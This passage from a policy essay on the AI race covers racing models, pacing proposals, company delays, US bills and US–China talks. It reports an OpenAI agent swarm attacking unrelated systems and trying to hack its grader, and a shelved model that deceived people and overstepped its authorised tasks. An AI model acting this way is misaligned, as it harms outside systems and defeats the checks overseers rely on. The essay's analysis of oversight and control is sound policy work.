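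Inspectors could provide the useful information without the harmful kind by reporting only whether a developer was keeping to the agreement, as the AI arms inspector described earlier would. This could reduce a risk that concerns Tan. He expects monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from AGI, but thinks a side that sees its rival about to win may launch an unsafe system in desperation.

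### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who criticize the argument for racing, identify four assumptions behind it: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, it matters greatly who that is, and someone else is racing or soon will be. If all four are true, a democracy that holds back might let a dictatorship dominate the world. Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote the growth model with Trammell, took this view in 2024. The online post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him calling the hope of an international treaty on safety "fanciful".

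A developer that cares only about humanity's survival still has good reason to race a careless rival. Suppose a careful developer working at its own pace would launch with a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, but a careless rival would launch first with a 15 percent risk. If the careful developer hurries, its own risk rises to 10 percent, but it has a 60 percent chance of launching first. Hurrying therefore lowers the overall risk from 15 percent to 12 percent.

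| Careful developer's choice | Rival's response | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't race | Launches first at 15% | 15% |
| Races and launches at 10% | Stays at 15% | 12% |
| Races and launches at 10% | Cuts corners, rising to 25% | 16% |
| Races, wins with a large lead and slows down, launching at 5% | Cuts corners, rising to 25% | 13% |

The more careful developer improves safety by racing if its rival doesn't react. If the rival responds by cutting more corners, racing makes things worse, unless the careful developer gains a large enough lead to slow down again before launching. The chance to slow down later is the best argument for staying ahead, and it agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. But the argument works only if the leader uses its lead to improve safety, and every developer is likely to think that it is the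 careful one. If the two are equally careless, it makes no difference to safety which of them wins.

A lead may also be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that domination might require being many steps ahead, and that a rival could catch up by stealing the model or copying its outputs. Better security would therefore serve both sides of this argument, since a developer whose work is easy to steal would risk losing its lead by pausing. The models don't measure how far American developers are ahead of Chinese ones, which has to be judged from the record of the race.

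There is also an argument that faster AI development makes the world more stable. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when governments may misjudge one another. If so, the uncertainty is a state risk, and reaching AGI sooner would shorten that period.

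Kreps's argument assumes that AGI would end the uncertainty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so two states might each expect to win a war. If AI then began improving itself quickly, a state might attack because it feared falling permanently behind. Kreps's argument is stronger if both sides reach AGI at about the same time and can tell that they have.

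A state that doesn't want to race could threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to build a superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could delay superintelligence but not prevent it permanently, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without large, easily attacked data centres. If cyberattacks stopped working, the threat would depend on missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer agreements that states can verify and enforce.

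### How much can one developer do?

UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that convincingly commits to more safety leads its competitors to slow down as well. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the difference between restraint by one firm and a rule that applies to every firm. Gan models three laboratories during the "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

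In one model, racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the rule that best served their joint interests, they would take 69 months and face a 4.1 percent chance. When only one laboratory follows the rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of competition in the model so that racing would produce that speed. The 75 percent is three times the upper end of the range that surveys support. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, as it is in the middle estimate of 5 percent, the model can't reproduce the assumed racing speed. The 69-month result therefore assumes a very dangerous world and isn't a recommended delay for ours.

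Gan's comparison of two reasons for racing is more useful. Each laboratory wants the prize for arriving first, and each ignores most of the danger its speed creates for the others. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, or 69 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent. Removing it second closes less of the gap, and the averages over the two orders are 65 and 44 percent respectively. This supports sharing the prize, as Tan suggests, rather than relying on liability alone.

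Complete openness would also end the race, because no laboratory could get ahead if all of them published their discoveries immediately. In the model, they slow to the same pace as under the common rule. But Gan considers only the risk of losing control of AI. Publishing everything would also give criminals and terrorists the most capable systems, so a rule that limits speed while keeping dangerous models secret looks safer.

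In Gan's model, safety requirements that don't slow development reduce the risk much less. Requiring every laboratory to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, five times the assumed share, would lower the risk only from 75 to 54 percent. An agreement to audit safety, like the one six American companies signed in September 2026, could still be valuable, but it doesn't slow the race in this model because each company gains as much as before from being first.

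## The record of attempts to slow or steer AI development

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter in which it asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. No laboratory paused, and no government imposed the moratorium that the signatories wanted if the laboratories did not act. Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

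Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants to slow AI development but still thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Shane Legg had a similar doubt in 2008 about doing safety research without a concrete design. But a pause in 2023 could have given companies and governments some practice at pausing. When the industry's leaders asked for a slowdown three years later, nobody had built the means to enforce one.

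In July 2026, 1,224 employees of the companies building the most capable models signed a short statement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people could sign without believing that the time had come. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan argue that the United States should prepare in this way, by taking the steps that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

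### The September essay and the replies

Amodei gave two reasons for going further than the employees. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet.

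Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He gives no figure for the rate of safety progress this assumes.

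Rival chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported his proposal within days, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026) describes Hassabis as more cautious than the other two. Although their support did not require any of them to slow down, it is what the racing models predict of firms that would rather not race but would lose too much by stopping alone.

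President Trump refused. Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he dismissed the idea of worldwide controls on AI at the assembly and said America would encourage the technology, "not rein it in".

Beijing's answer was less clear. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global decisions about it. Alberto also attributes a hostile remark to President Xi Jinping. But when Xi visited the White House later that month, he said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), and China's ambassador to the UN called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. Neither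 statement commits China to a slowdown, but they suggest that Beijing objects more to one designed in America than to slowing down at all. That would leave a little more room for negotiation than Trump's answer does.

### What the companies have delayed

On November 30 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but says Anthropic must slow down enough to proceed safely. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company has delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants to use the time to protect the model against theft and improve alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Several dozen technical staff have moved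 to safety and related work, and more than a hundred others are to follow.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers may use the model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved the finished model after alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Weeks later, in November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Cancelling a release protects customers from a bad model, but it doesn't by itself stop a developer from building the next one.

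In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates how much Anthropic's measures would slow AI down. The figures below are medians. Those for the two waiting periods assume that developers keep to them the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
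| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay shrinks to a few days because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Its staff can keep running smaller experiments, improving existing models and using them to write code. When the big run starts in January, it can use everything they have learned since November, which makes up for most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model's estimate of the delay is slightly too low, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

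A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every model in the chain. Researchers have to build each new model with slightly older tools, which delays both that model and the next one. The wait also gives safety researchers two weeks with the best model before their colleagues in capability research can use it.

Two or three days is a poor measure of the pretraining delay's value, though. Anthropic said the delay was meant to make the next model safer. If a hundred extra people find faults that would otherwise have remained in the finished system, the delay could be valuable even though dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same date. Nobody outside the company can tell whether they are finding such faults.

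Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that outsiders can't confirm Anthropic's six-week delay in training its latest model, since they never saw the original start date and won't see the run begin. The article still accepts that the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in October in the filing for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. It also points out that the company held back its Mythos model for four months earlier in the year, a larger sacrifice that drew much less attention. Investors did not treat the six-week delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although index funds were also buying that day.

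### How much of a lead is there to spend?

If America slows down and China doesn't, the time available is roughly the length of America's lead. According to WPXI, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump said the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people think it is two years. The AI Futures Project estimates four to eight months. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei says, especially when judged by whether China would push the frontier forward by itself.

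Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. The AI Futures Project thinks a rival four to eight months behind would still need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. That is possible if the rival progresses more slowly than the leader did. Suppose America passed China's present level six months ago and China covers the same ground at half the speed. America would be six months ahead but could stop for a year before losing its lead.

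Trump cited the US lead in AI as a reason not to slow down. The lead is a better reason to slow down, because a country that is eighteen months ahead can spend a year on safety work without losing its lead, which a country only two months ahead can't do.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about whether a year would be enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" and says little about other countries in his second essay. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any estimate of America's lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence, he thinks America should resume as slowly as it could without losing. In the earlier example, a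 year of delay removed only about a third of the remaining danger, even with AI making safety research four times as fast. That reduction would not be enough to make a large risk very small.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline on delay

Governments that adopt pacing will want to promise that the danger will stay below some limit and that the country won't fall behind. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a regulator can keep both promises. The first is a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe each month. The second is a deadline under which no stage of AI progress may arrive more than a fixed number of months late.

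Gan uses the AI Futures Project scenario from his paper on racing laboratories, in which development at full speed takes 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during that time. Three quarters of that danger falls in the last three months. The deadline allows 12 months of delay, so development can take at most 30 months. The hazard is capped at about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, or 4.9 percent a month in total.

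Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits, so safety work has to halve the danger nearly six times. If the companies put all their computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months in the main scenario, and the whole job takes at least 17.2 months, which is within the 30-month limit. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the job takes more than 30 months, and no rule can meet both the danger ceiling and the time limit.

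The 57 percent is a bare minimum, because it leaves no computing power for development. Gan then describes a policy that works in practice if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as he assumes:

1. For the first 12 months, all computing power goes to safety research and AI gets no more capable.
2. Development then follows the same course it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late.

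Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so it quadruples in a year. Development that would have needed half of the original supply then needs an eighth of the new supply, and the rest can go to more safety work. At the 69 percent level, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent.

Customers get no service until the 30 months are over, so they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research is as productive as the main scenario assumes, a gentler version needs only 7.5 months of learning, and customers lose 4.1 percent.

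The 8 percent figure depends on the hazard staying well below the ceiling until the final stage. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 77 percent, slightly worse than going at full speed. A politician who hears "less than 2 percent a month" may not realise how quickly the risk adds up.

Gan says these inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not estimates. The most important one is the productivity of safety research. The AI Futures Project guessed that strict outside assessment of each company would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats this as equivalent to a one-year pause at the start, which implies that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger, or about 64 percent over a year. The earlier examples here assumed 10 percent a year. At that rate, meeting the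 same ceiling would take at least 14 years, even if all computing power went to safety.

Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent. In his calculations, a lower risk doesn't affect feasibility because he lowers the ceiling along with it. But if the regulator kept the ceiling unchanged and full speed carried only a 5 percent risk, the final model would be about twice as dangerous as permitted instead of 57 times, and a little over three months of safety work could be enough.

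I find two other assumptions harder to accept.

Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling under any rule, but a company that sold nothing for 30 months would struggle to pay for the chips. In his main scenario, he also assumes that what researchers learn from an early model protects people from all later ones. This assumption is hard to reconcile with Amodei's remark about bacteria, and the policy becomes harder to carry out if early lessons lose their value as models change.

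### What inspectors would have to see

The AI Futures Project has proposed four ways to control the pace of a company's AI development. The table gives the project's example of each and what Gan thinks an enforcer would need to know.

| Option | Example | What an enforcer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | That none of it trains or improves models |
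| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | What each computing job is for |
| Older models for AI research | Nine months behind the newest | Which model the researchers are using |
| Limit on risk | 1% a month for each company | How dangerous the company's systems are |

The first option is the easiest to check. Large collections of AI chips are hard to hide, and Gan cites work suggesting that inspectors could distinguish training from serving customers. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because a model in training spends much of its time generating answers, as it does when serving customers. Checking the second and third options depends on people inside the company describing their work honestly. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a very short version of the third, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides what counts as capability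 research.

The fourth option limits what actually matters, but nobody knows how to measure it. Amodei proposes blocking models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He still thinks the government should be able to block a model, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risk against their own gain.

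Embedded evaluators could help with the middle two options, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have so far let evaluators in without giving them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. An American evaluator in an American company is also much easier to arrange than a Chinese one would be.

### Bills and talks in December 2026

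Congress has passed none of this. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans but could move when Democrats take control of both houses in January. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in force.

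- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Only the third bill deals directly with pace, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is as long as the whole dangerous period in Gan's scenario. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complains about this mismatch between the speed of AI and the speed of politics. Any of the bills would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

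Amodei's five principles go further than the FRONTIER Act. He wants risk assessments before training and internal use as well as before release, mandatory outside testing, embedded evaluators, a 60-to-90-day waiting period, and a power to stop models whose safety lags behind their capabilities. He also wants states to remain free to pass tougher laws in most areas. Six weeks earlier, Politico had published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, under which the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), that draft would have overridden some state laws, and the company said it would rewrite the wording. The text Anthropic's lobbyists now support will be better evidence of its position than Amodei's essay.

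Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump prefers voluntary rules. In September, six technology executives signed his White House accord, which asks companies for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee it all. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

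Most countries that want binding rules are not building the most capable AI systems. Twenty-two leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, have asked UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI passes agreed thresholds. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) does not list the United States, China, Britain or France among the signatories. At the Security Council, Amodei and Altman both asked for international standards, while the White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator.

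In September, the United States and China decided to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. According to the US Treasury secretary, Trump and Xi also agreed at their November meeting in China that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though neither government put this in a written statement. The incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't let either side check how fast the other is developing AI, which an agreement on pace would require.

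Britain will try again in 2027, when it leads the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. The United States and China belong to the G20, so Britain would at least be putting the compact to the governments that did not join the September statement.

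### Changing the order instead of the speed

Differential technological development requires less of rivals. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom suggested holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective gear developed before better biological weapons, and defences against nanotechnology developed before many countries could attack with it.

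Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, revived the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023) under the name "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. He wants people to build technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as clean indoor air, early detection of disease and software that is hard to break into. He also wants these technologies to work without giving control to one government or company, since anyone with that much power would be a danger too.

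The main advantage of speeding up defences is that nobody has to wait for an agreement. A city that filters viruses from its air is safer whatever others do, whereas a developer that pauses alone may just fall behind its competitors. The gains can also be large, as in the earlier example of ten dangerous inventions where only the defences came faster.

The main objection is that protective tools often make AI more capable in general. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, which is why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Alignment research has the same problem. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, partly to make AI do what people want. OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT, whose success drew far more money and competition into the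 field.

Such research can still be worthwhile, but its benefit has to outweigh the lost time. Suppose superintelligence would carry a 5 percent risk at launch, and each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. A new alignment method cuts the risk by a fifth, to 4 percent, but also makes AI more useful and so brings the launch forward. If the launch comes one year sooner, the risk is about 4.4 percent, which is still lower than it would have been without the method. With a launch three years sooner, the risk is about 5.5 percent, which is higher than it would have been without the method.

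Developers have a reason to call their own work defensive, and almost any improvement can be described that way. The clearest cases of defensive work, such as paying people to repair software, screening DNA orders or stockpiling masks, don't involve building better AI. These measures protect against what people might do with AI but would do much less against a superintelligence with the wrong goals, as Buterin seems to accept. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he proposed equipping large AI installations with hardware that would let the world cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two if defence was not enough.
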